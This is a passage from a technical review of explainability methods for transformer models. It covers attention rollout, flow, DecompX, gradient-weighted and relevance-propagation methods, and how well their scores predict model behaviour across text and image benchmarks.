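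| (−2, 0) | 2.00 | 21% | 7 − 9, set to 0 | 0% |

The third token's contribution opposes the output, yet measuring contributions by vector length assigns it 21% of the total. ALTI assigns it zero, so it can't be distinguished from a token that contributed nothing. ALTI then multiplies the layers' matrices, as rollout does. It accounts for the residual connection and normalisation in the attention block, but not the feed-forward network.

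*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer, runs the rest of the layer and measures how much the direction of each output vector changes. The measurement covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward network, and needs no rule for dividing a nonlinear function's output among its inputs. However, it requires a new calculation for every token in every layer, and rollout is still needed to combine the layers' scores into scores for the whole model.

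Like rollout, these methods are class-agnostic, because they read only the CLS row of the final product.

### Following vectors instead of shares

In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) called the use of rollout the most important weakness of earlier methods, including their own GlobEnc. Rollout reduces each contribution to a single number before moving to the next layer, so it loses the contribution's direction. Suppose a token reaches the output by two routes, as the vectors (0.3, 0) and (−0.2, 0). Their lengths add up to 0.5, but the vectors add up to (0.1, 0), which has length 0.1.

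DecompX keeps the vectors and represents the one at each position as a sum of parts, one for each input token. It passes these parts through each layer separately. At the attention sublayer, position i receives a weighted mixture of the other positions' parts, and the parts for the same input token, such as "key", are added together. The residual connection adds the old parts to the new ones, and normalisation divides them all by the same standard deviation.

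DecompX treats the activation function as a straight line through zero. If the function's total input is 2 and its output is 1, the slope is 0.5, so DecompX multiplies each token's part of the input by 0.5. The parts then add up to the real output, but parts divided another way could also add up to it. Modarressi and colleagues chose the line for its simplicity.

The learned constants, or biases, don't belong to any token. DecompX divides them among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product of each token's part of the representation with the bias vector. Leaving the biases out had only a slight effect on performance, but the scores would no longer add up to the model's output.

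Finally, DecompX passes the parts of the CLS vector through the classifier. Each token gets a positive or negative score for every class, and the token scores for a class add up to the model's score for that class. In tests that removed one component of DecompX at a time, removing the classifier worsened the results more than removing the feed-forward networks or the biases.

DecompX still takes the attention weights as given. If the word "not" changes the prediction mainly by redirecting attention to other words, DecompX attributes the change to those words. GlobEnc and ALTI have the same limitation.

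### Weighting rollout by gradients

Abnar and Zuidema ended their 2020 paper by suggesting that gradients could adjust the attention weights. Chefer and colleagues did this in their first method, which later papers call Transformer attribution. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, then introduced a simpler method, often shortened to GAE. Both keep rollout's multiplication and change the matrix for each layer:

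| Method | Matrix for one layer |
|---|---|
| Rollout | I + mean(A) |
| Transformer attribution | I + mean((∇A ⊙ R)⁺) |
| GAE | I + mean((∇A ⊙ A)⁺) |

A is a head's attention matrix, ∇A is the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, and the mean is over heads. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign replaces negative results with zero. The GAE paper writes its step as R ← R + ĀR, where R is the running product and Ā is the gradient-weighted average. This is the same as multiplying R by I + Ā.

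Suppose a position attends to an image patch with a weight of 0.9 in one head and 0.1 in another. Rollout uses the average, 0.5, for every class. GAE first multiplies each weight by its gradient for the class. If the gradients for "cat" are 0.5 and −0.4, the products are 0.45 and −0.04. GAE sets the negative product to zero and averages, which gives 0.225. If the gradients for "dog" are −0.5 and 0.4, the result is only 0.02, so the patch counts much more towards "cat" than towards "dog". The gradients also give more weight to heads that affect the class. However, because GAE sets negative products to zero, its map shows only evidence for a class, and evidence against the class is never subtracted.

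In Transformer attribution, R stands for relevance rather than the running product. The method computes relevance using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which was developed in 2015 to explain image classifiers. LRP gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 0.8, they get 0.6 and 0.2, so the total stays the same.

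This rule has two problems in transformers. At a residual connection, the two branches might contribute 1,001 and −1,000 to a total of 1, which makes their relevance enormous. When a layer multiplies attention weights by value vectors, both factors are fully responsible for the product, so the rule gives all the relevance to each and doubles the total. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance in both cases to keep the total constant.

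GAE drops the relevance calculation and needs only an ordinary backward pass, which makes it easier to implement. It also handles models in which text tokens attend to image patches, or a decoder attends to an encoder. It keeps a separate table of scores for each such combination, such as text to image. The scores start at zero and increase whenever a layer moves information from one to the other. In an object detector, each row of the table gives a map for one detected object.

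Neither method measures the strength of the residual connection. The identity matrix has a fixed size, while the gradient term can be any size. Multiplying all the class scores by 10 wouldn't change the model's choice of class, but it would make the gradients ten times as large and give attention ten times as much weight relative to the identity matrix. When GAE combines text and image tables, it rescales the attention part of each row to sum to 1 before adding the identity matrix, which restores rollout's equal split.

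Reviewers still treat attention rollout and attention flow as standard. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) lists both as representative of their approach to transformers and notes that residual paths still complicate attribution.

### Gradient-weighted capacities for flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht applied the same idea to flow in 2025. Their Generalized Attention Flow has three versions, which differ only in the capacities of the edges:

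- AF uses mean(A), the average attention weight.
- GF uses mean((∇A)⁺), the average positive gradient.
- AGF uses mean((A ⊙ ∇A)⁺), the average positive product of the two.

AGF's capacities are the same gradient-weighted averages that GAE uses, so the two methods differ in how they combine the layers and in whether they include the residual connection. In the patch example, AGF gives the edge a capacity of 0.225 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". GF gives 0.25 and 0.20, because it ignores how much attention the patch received. A weight near zero can still have a large gradient, and GF would then assign a large capacity to an edge that carries almost no attention.

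GF and AGF are class-specific. Unlike AF, they also use gradients that stop the joint flow from starting at output positions the classifier doesn't use. If the classifier uses only the CLS vector, changing another position's attention in the top layer can't affect the class score, so the gradients there are zero. Those edges therefore have no capacity, and all the flow has to start from CLS.

The capacities include no residual term in any version, so flow can go straight down from a position only through that position's attention to itself. In BERT, most of a vector's content stays in place from layer to layer, so the capacities leave out the main route. AGF still did best in most of Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's own tests.

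### Relevance propagation through the whole model

Early uses of LRP on transformers were partial. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* used it to rank heads and stopped propagating relevance at the layer under study. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations are unreliable, and proposed more stable rules for both. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations left out the feed-forward networks.

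Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP to carry relevance from the output through the attention layers and back to the input tokens. The method doesn't average attention matrices or multiply them across layers, so it keeps nothing of rollout or flow. It is class-specific because it starts from a single output, such as a class score or the score for the next word. It also assigns relevance to vectors inside the model, and takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, so it isn't limited to encoders.

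*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives a compact formula for this kind of calculation:

relevance = x ⊙ ∇̃z

Here x is the input, z is the output being explained, and ∇̃ is a gradient computed with modified rules at activation functions, attention and normalisation. A token's score is the sum of its entries and can be positive or negative. The paper applies the method to forecasting models and averages the absolute relevance over many samples to estimate which inputs matter to a forecast.

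LRP's modified rule for an activation function is the same as the straight line in DecompX. It passes relevance through the function unchanged, which means replacing the function's true slope with its output divided by its input. If a program also treats the attention weights and standard deviations as constants, the model becomes a linear function of its token vectors, and one backward pass gives the same scores for a class as DecompX, apart from the biases. LRP can go further by also sending relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a word that matters because it redirects attention can get some of the credit.

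Two newer papers address the remaining problems. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions ignored positional encoding, the information about each token's place in the sequence. Some relevance belongs to a token's position rather than its identity, and if it is left out, the total relevance no longer stays constant. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) deals with the work of writing rules for each new model. Its method, DynamicLRP, runs on the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already records to compute gradients. It works backwards through this graph and normally processes an operation once all the relevance from later operations has arrived. Where it can't yet divide the relevance, it records the necessary steps as a "promise" and completes them later.

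### What the corrections cost

The table compares the methods that produce scores for a whole model.

| Method | How it combines layers | Class-specific | Computation beyond running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc and ALTI | Multiplies matrices | No | A vector for every pair of positions in each layer |
| DecompX | Carries n parts per position | Yes, with signs | About n times as much as running the model |
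| Transformer attribution | Multiplies matrices | Yes, positive evidence only | One backward pass and one relevance pass |
| GAE | Multiplies matrices | Yes, positive evidence only | One backward pass |
| GF and AGF | Joint maximum flow | Yes, positive evidence only | One backward pass and one flow calculation |
| AttnLRP | Follows the model's own operations backwards | Yes, with signs | About one backward pass |

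GlobEnc's vectors take more arithmetic than rollout's averages, but the amount still grows with n². In a 12-layer BERT model, weighting and adding the vectors takes about six times as many multiplications as the attention products. Modarressi and colleagues computed all their weight-based and length-based maps for 256 sentences in five seconds, while a method that calculates gradients between the vectors of neighbouring layers took about two hours.

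DecompX needs much more memory and computation on long inputs. With 512 tokens and 768 entries per vector, it tracks about 201 million numbers in each layer, compared with about 393,000 in an ordinary run. Its computation grows with the cube of the input length because it finds the sources of every position's vector, even though the classifier uses only one. Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to evaluate it on GPT-2 or T5. AttnLRP avoids this extra work because its backward pass follows only the output being explained, much as computing one row of rollout avoids computing the whole matrix.

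## How well the scores predict what the model does

No one knows exactly how much each token contributed to a transformer's output, so researchers test rollout and flow scores indirectly. They compare the scores with what the model does when tokens are missing, with its gradients, or with the parts of the input that people consider important. In encoders, rollout usually does better than a random ranking. Whether it does better than raw attention depends on the task, and how it ranks against other methods can depend on how the test hides tokens.

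### What the tests measure

In an ablation test, a researcher removes or replaces one token at a time and records how much the model's output changes. The rank correlation between these changes and the attribution scores is 1 if both put the tokens in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Unlike Shapley values, an ablation test can miss redundant evidence.

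Gradients take less computation, because one backward pass covers every token. But they measure the response to tiny changes in a token's vector, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the token. Researchers also dispute how reliable such explanations are. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cites findings that heat maps from some methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters and can be altered by invisibly small changes to a picture. So when attention scores disagree with gradients, either could be wrong.

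Masking tests hide many tokens at once, starting with the highest scores. Two common measures are

AOPC(k) = average of (p − pₖ)

LOdds(k) = average of log(pₖ / p)

where p is the predicted class's probability for the full input and pₖ is its probability after masking the top k% of tokens. If masking lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, that input contributes 0.30 to the AOPC and −0.41 to the log-odds score (which, despite its name, compares probabilities and not odds). A better ranking gives a higher AOPC and a lower log-odds score. Researchers often repeat the test with the lowest-scored tokens. A good ranking should then barely change the prediction, so a low AOPC is better.

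For images, researchers usually delete more and more of the picture, plot the model's confidence and report the area under the curve (AUC). A low deletion AUC means confidence fell quickly. In an insertion test, they start with an empty picture and add the highest-scored patches first, so a high AUC is better.

The main weakness of masking is that masked inputs are unlike the training data. A classifier that has never seen a photograph covered in black squares may lose confidence because of the squares rather than what they hide. Retraining the model on masked pictures avoids this, but the test then measures a different model. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tried nine ways of filling the deleted areas on a vision transformer, with 6,000 explanations in all. The deletion test's ranking of attribution methods depended too much on the fill to be reliable, and the insertion test's ranking was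 only slightly more stable.

Other tests measure how much the high-scoring tokens overlap with words that annotators marked or with the outline of an object. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, these tests measure plausibility. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and score badly on these tests.

### The 2020 experiments

Abnar and Zuidema ran their main test on 2,000 sentences from the verb-number task, using their six-layer encoder. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the average rank correlation between these changes and the CLS token's scores, with rollout and flow computed from the input up to each layer.

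| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agree with ablation far better than raw attention does. The correlations with gradients there are 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema concluded that flow was more reliable than rollout. The gradient correlations support this, but the two methods agree with ablation equally well.

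Raw attention from the first layer, where the tokens haven't mixed yet, does much better than raw attention from the last layer. Its correlation with ablation is 0.69, almost as high as the best results for rollout and flow, and computing it takes only one row of one averaged matrix. Its correlation with gradients is 0.53, about the same as rollout's. In this model, rollout and flow are a large improvement on last-layer attention, but by the ablation measure they barely improve on first-layer attention.

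The first column also shows that the test must have counted CLS as one of the tokens. In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the residual step, which halves all the CLS token's weights and adds 0.5 to its weight on itself. This leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged, so only a change in the rank of CLS can explain why the correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.32. One token can have a large effect in a short sentence. Among seven positions, moving a token from last place to first lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.25. A program that drops CLS before ranking the tokens could therefore get quite different results from the same model.

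Flow's correlation stays at about 0.70 from layer 3 onwards. This would happen if most flows had already reached the limits set by layer 1, since later layers could then no longer change the scores. Abnar and Zuidema don't report how many flows had reached those limits.

The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention almost disappeared in a pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. Over 100 sentences, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The correlations varied by about ±0.2 between sentences, so differences this small in a sample of 100 could be due to chance. The paper gives no ablation results for DistilBERT, so it is hard to tell whether the correlations were low because of the attention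 scores or the gradients.

Abnar and Zuidema also examined individual predictions. In one example, the model had to predict whether the verb after "here the NNS differ in that the female" would be singular or plural, and got it wrong. NNS stands for an unspecified plural noun. Both methods gave it a relatively high score, although it isn't the subject of the missing verb. Changing NNS to a singular noun reversed the model's answer, so in this case the scores did identify a word that caused the mistake.

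Abnar and Zuidema also tested two sentences in which BERT had to predict a hidden pronoun. They compared BERT's probabilities for "his" and "her" with the scores each method assigned from the pronoun's position to the two people in the sentence. In "The author talked to Sara about his/her book", rollout and flow matched BERT's preferred pronoun, but last-layer raw attention did not. In "Mary convinced John of his/her love", only flow matched it. A method that picked one of the two people at random would match BERT in both sentences a quarter of the time, so flow's success is very weak evidence.

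Chefer and colleagues criticised the 2020 paper for comparing rollout and flow with raw attention but no other attribution method, and for lacking a benchmark independent of the network under study. The first criticism is fair. It is less clear that a benchmark should be independent of the network, because faithfulness means agreement with that network.

### Text classifiers

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared the scores with other methods, which the 2020 paper had not done. They tested 14 methods on BERT classifiers, with a separate model for each of five datasets: SST-2, full film reviews from IMDB, reviews from Yelp and Amazon, and news articles in four categories from AG News. They masked the top 10% to 90% of tokens, in steps of 10 percentage points, and averaged the AOPC. AF is their plain joint flow, and AGF is the version whose capacities combine attention with gradients.

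| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| AF | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| AGF | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

On the four datasets other than IMDB, AF did better than raw attention, while rollout did worse and came last of all 14 methods. On log-odds scores, rollout's results are the same, but AF also falls behind raw attention on Yelp. AGF had the highest AOPC on every dataset except Yelp, where a partial form of relevance propagation scored highest, at 0.443. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute the Yelp exception to slang and typing errors in the reviews, but they didn't test that explanation.

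When they masked the lowest-scored tokens, rollout again did worse than raw attention on every dataset except IMDB. The result for AF is less clear because its Amazon values, an AOPC of 0.388 and a log-odds score of −1.923, are identical to those from the top-token test. If these values were correct, masking the least important tokens would affect the predictions as much as masking the most important ones. No other method has a bottom-token AOPC above 0.18 on Amazon, so this is probably a copying error. On the other four datasets, AF did better than raw attention on two and worse on two, and its lead on Yelp was tiny (0.153 against 0.157).

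The ranking of methods can change with the measure, even when the masked tokens are the same. AOPC measures how much confidence the model loses, while accuracy changes only when the model's answer changes. On AG News, rollout had the lowest AOPC of any method, but masking its top-scored tokens reduced the classifier's accuracy to an average of 0.63, which tied with AGF for the third-best result. The accuracy results for raw attention are an unreliable comparison because 19 of the 20 entries match those for gradients, which suggests another copying error.

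These results are clear evidence against rollout, at least as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran it, for this kind of classifier. They are weaker evidence about flow as Abnar and Zuidema defined it, because AF solves a joint problem and has no residual term.

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, also included rollout in a comparison of 12 methods on BERT, using SST-2, IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. Rollout wasn't among the top three in their test of the highest-scored tokens. Their own method came first, with an AOPC that averaged 1.30 times the best competing result. However, it makes many candidate maps for each input and discards those that do badly in a deletion test very similar to the one they then used to compare the methods. Rollout has no such step, so part of the gap may come from this selection.

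### Photographs

Rollout has done better on images. Chefer and colleagues tested six methods on a 12-layer vision transformer with ImageNet's validation pictures. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve. They also compared the maps with the outlines of objects in 4,276 pictures. The overlap in the last column is the area the bright region and the object share, divided by the area that either covers. All values are percentages.

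| Method | Top pixels masked first (lower is better) | Bottom pixels masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Transformer attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

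Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks, weights the features in one layer by the gradient of a class score. Partial LRP stops relevance propagation at the last attention layer. Rollout beat raw attention and came second or third on every measure, although the tests came from the developers of the winning method.

Multiplying across layers may matter less than rollout's lead over last-layer attention suggests. Chefer and colleagues tested a version of Transformer attribution that used only the last layer. Its area for masking the top pixels, where lower is better, was 18.01, slightly worse than the full method's 17.03 but better than rollout's 20.05. In this model, adding gradients and relevance to a single layer improved the scores more than combining the attention weights of all 12 layers.

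### Pictures with several classes

ImageNet pictures usually have one main subject, which suits a class-agnostic method. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) also tested pictures with two classes, from the VOC and COCO datasets. The researchers removed 196 patches one at a time, once from lowest score to highest and once from highest to lowest, and subtracted the area under the second curve from the area under the first. A larger difference is better.

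| Pictures | Rollout | LRP | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

On ImageNet, rollout reached 70% of the score of BiCAM, the paper's own class-specific method, but only 32% on VOC and 41% on COCO. Because rollout is class-agnostic, its top patches may cover objects of another class as well as the predicted one. Removing those patches takes away evidence for both classes, so the prediction changes slowly.

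Poolpol and colleagues separated the effect of class information from the effect of the method. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They made a class-agnostic version of each class-specific method by using absolute gradients and averaging the maps over the three classes. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for 116 test scans.

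| Method | Deletion AUC (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.512 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.407 |
| Rollout | 0.413 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout, one class | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout, averaged over classes | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM, one class | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 |

Once averaging removed the class information from gradient-weighted rollout, its lead over ordinary rollout shrank from 0.077 to 0.004. Grad-CAM became worse than rollout. This suggests that rollout's main weakness in this test was that it can't distinguish classes, although averaging is only one way to remove class information and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim it is the best. Last-layer attention did as well as rollout, so combining the layers brought no benefit here.

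The model was only 57% accurate on a hard three-way task. An explanation can be faithful to a poor model, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, but a more accurate model might give different results.

### How the mask can decide the result

The breast MRI study also shows that the way patches are removed can hide differences between methods. When Poolpol and colleagues replaced patches with a black value far outside the range of the scans, the deletion AUC was 0.355 for a random ranking and 0.346 for the best method, because deleting patches in almost any order ruined the prediction. They then tried attention masking, which stops the model from attending to a patch and leaves the other pixels unchanged. With this method, the AUC was 0.512 for the random ranking and 0.336 for the best methods. They consider attention masking the most principled option because it removes a patch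 from the computation without adding anything to the image.

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, the fill used for deleted pixels changed the ranking much more. The researchers trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on maps of semiconductor wafers that show where the faulty chips are. They compared its rollout maps with Grad-CAM maps from three other networks. When they set deleted pixels to zero, rollout had the best (lowest) deletion AUC, averaging 0.211 over three training runs, against 0.432 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM. A random ranking of ViT-Tiny's pixels scored 0.480. When they blurred the pixels instead, rollout's AUC rose from 0.221 to 0.693 in the run they compared, and rollout fell from first place to third.

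Zero is the natural fill for these maps because it already represents the background. The researchers suggest that blurring a small cluster of faulty chips leaves enough of the pattern for the model to recognise it, so rollout's sharply focused attention maps score badly even if they mark the right place. This is plausible, but it means that you can't tell from a deletion score alone whether the attention map is bad or the fill is ineffective.

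They also tested RISE, which runs the model on 4,000 randomly masked copies of a picture and scores each area by how confident the model is when that area is visible. Rollout needs only one run. With zero fill, RISE reached 0.093 on ViT-Tiny, much better than rollout. RISE has an advantage in this test because both RISE and the test measure what happens when parts of the picture are hidden.

Rollout did well on wafers but not on photographs. On MVTec AD, a collection of pictures of manufactured objects with and without defects, the researchers used a ViT-Tiny pretrained on ImageNet. Rollout's deletion AUC was 0.770, the worst of the four native pairings of model and method, while RISE reached 0.656 on the same transformer. The images, the task and the training had all changed, so the experiment can't show which caused the reversal.

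### Agreement with people's annotations

On the same photographs, rollout's maps overlapped most with the defect outlines, scoring 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other networks. An engineer comparing the maps by eye would probably prefer rollout, but deleting its top-scored pixels affected the prediction least. This is the clearest case in these tests of a plausible map that is not faithful, at least as far as deletion can measure faithfulness.

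Another reason to doubt overlap with objects as a test is that it assumes a model's evidence for an object lies where the object is. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied the final classifier to the vector at each patch position inside vision transformers. In most of these models, patches on the object scored higher for its class than the background did. In DeiT-S/16, this was true of only 1.4% of pictures, although the model still classified accurately. They did not test rollout, which traces content back to the input instead of classifying the vectors, but their result shows that an accurate model can hold its class information in unexpected places.

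For text, Chefer and colleagues used film reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported the sentiment. They measured how well each method's 10 to 80 highest-scored tokens for a BERT classifier matched those passages. Transformer attribution matched them better than rollout and the other baselines throughout that range. It also led on images, but the text test measures only how well the scores agree with human judgement.

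In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa to recognise biased news sentences. They compared last-layer attention, rollout and gradient-weighted attention with the words that experts had marked as biased. No method did best on every model. The experts' judgments are an uncertain standard, since their agreement on which sentences were biased was only 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's formula for rollout puts the layer 1 matrix on the left of the product and the top layer's matrix on the right. If the researchers' code follows this formula, it computes something other than rollout.

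*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), a sentiment study, found that rollout often highlighted CLS, punctuation and common words such as "the", while integrated gradients highlighted words that expressed an opinion. The researchers judged this by inspecting examples. A reader would find these rollout maps unhelpful, but inspection can't rule out that the model relied on the tokens rollout highlighted.

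### Comparing the results by condition

The table below lists the tests that compared rollout with raw attention on the same encoder. The raw attention comes from the last layer, though Azarkhalili and Libbrecht don't specify the layer for their text datasets.

| Task | Model | Measure | Raw attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | 6-layer encoder | Correlation with ablation (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.71 |
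| SST-2 sentiment | DistilBERT | Correlation with gradients (higher is better) | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| SST-2 sentiment | BERT | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.348 | 0.322 |
| IMDB sentiment | BERT | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.329 | 0.354 |
| ImageNet | 12-layer vision transformer | Accuracy area (lower is better) | 23.99 | 20.05 |
| Wafer maps | ViT-Tiny | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.367 | 0.211 |
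| Defects in photographs | Pretrained ViT-Tiny | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.857 | 0.770 |
| Breast MRI | Vision transformer for slices | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.407 | 0.413 |

The results vary most with the type of input. On images, rollout beat last-layer attention in three tests and roughly matched it in the fourth. On text with a full-size BERT model, it did worse on four of five datasets. One possible reason is that rollout counts all of BERT's attention to separator tokens, which often receive a lot of attention but add little to the output. Vision transformers have no such separators. No one has tested this explanation directly. A simple first test would be a benchmark that removes separators and CLS before ranking the tokens.

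Model size has no clear effect. ViT-Tiny, with about 5 million parameters, produced both rollout's best deletion score and its worst. The verb-number encoder and DistilBERT both have six layers, but rollout's correlation with gradients was 0.54 in one and 0.13 in the other. These models also differed in their task and training, so the comparison can't isolate size. The study of media bias compared base and large versions of the same models, but it measured agreement with experts, not faithfulness.

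The task may matter more. In the verb-number task, one or two words usually decide the answer, and on a wafer map the faulty chips often form a compact pattern. Sentiment can depend on many words across a review, some of which reverse the meaning of others, and rollout cannot represent a word that counts against the prediction. IMDB is an exception. Its reviews are long and full of opinions, yet it was the only text dataset on which rollout beat raw attention in Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's tests.

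The way an encoder produces its output also limits where rollout applies. Swin, an image transformer, has no CLS token and restricts attention to small windows, so rollout has no single output row to read and no global attention matrices to multiply. The industrial audit therefore used Grad-CAM for it. The age-prediction models of Biccari and colleagues average their final vectors, and rollout's full ranking for these models was almost unrelated to one from SHAP. In decoders, causal masking also biases rollout. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) found that rollout was barely better than random at locating the evidence for answers. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which tested models that combine vision and language, found that rollout did worse than raw attention in every deletion and insertion test.

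None of these image tests included attention flow. The evidence that separate flows predict an encoder's behaviour still comes mainly from 2,000 verb-number sentences and 100 film-review sentences in the 2020 paper.
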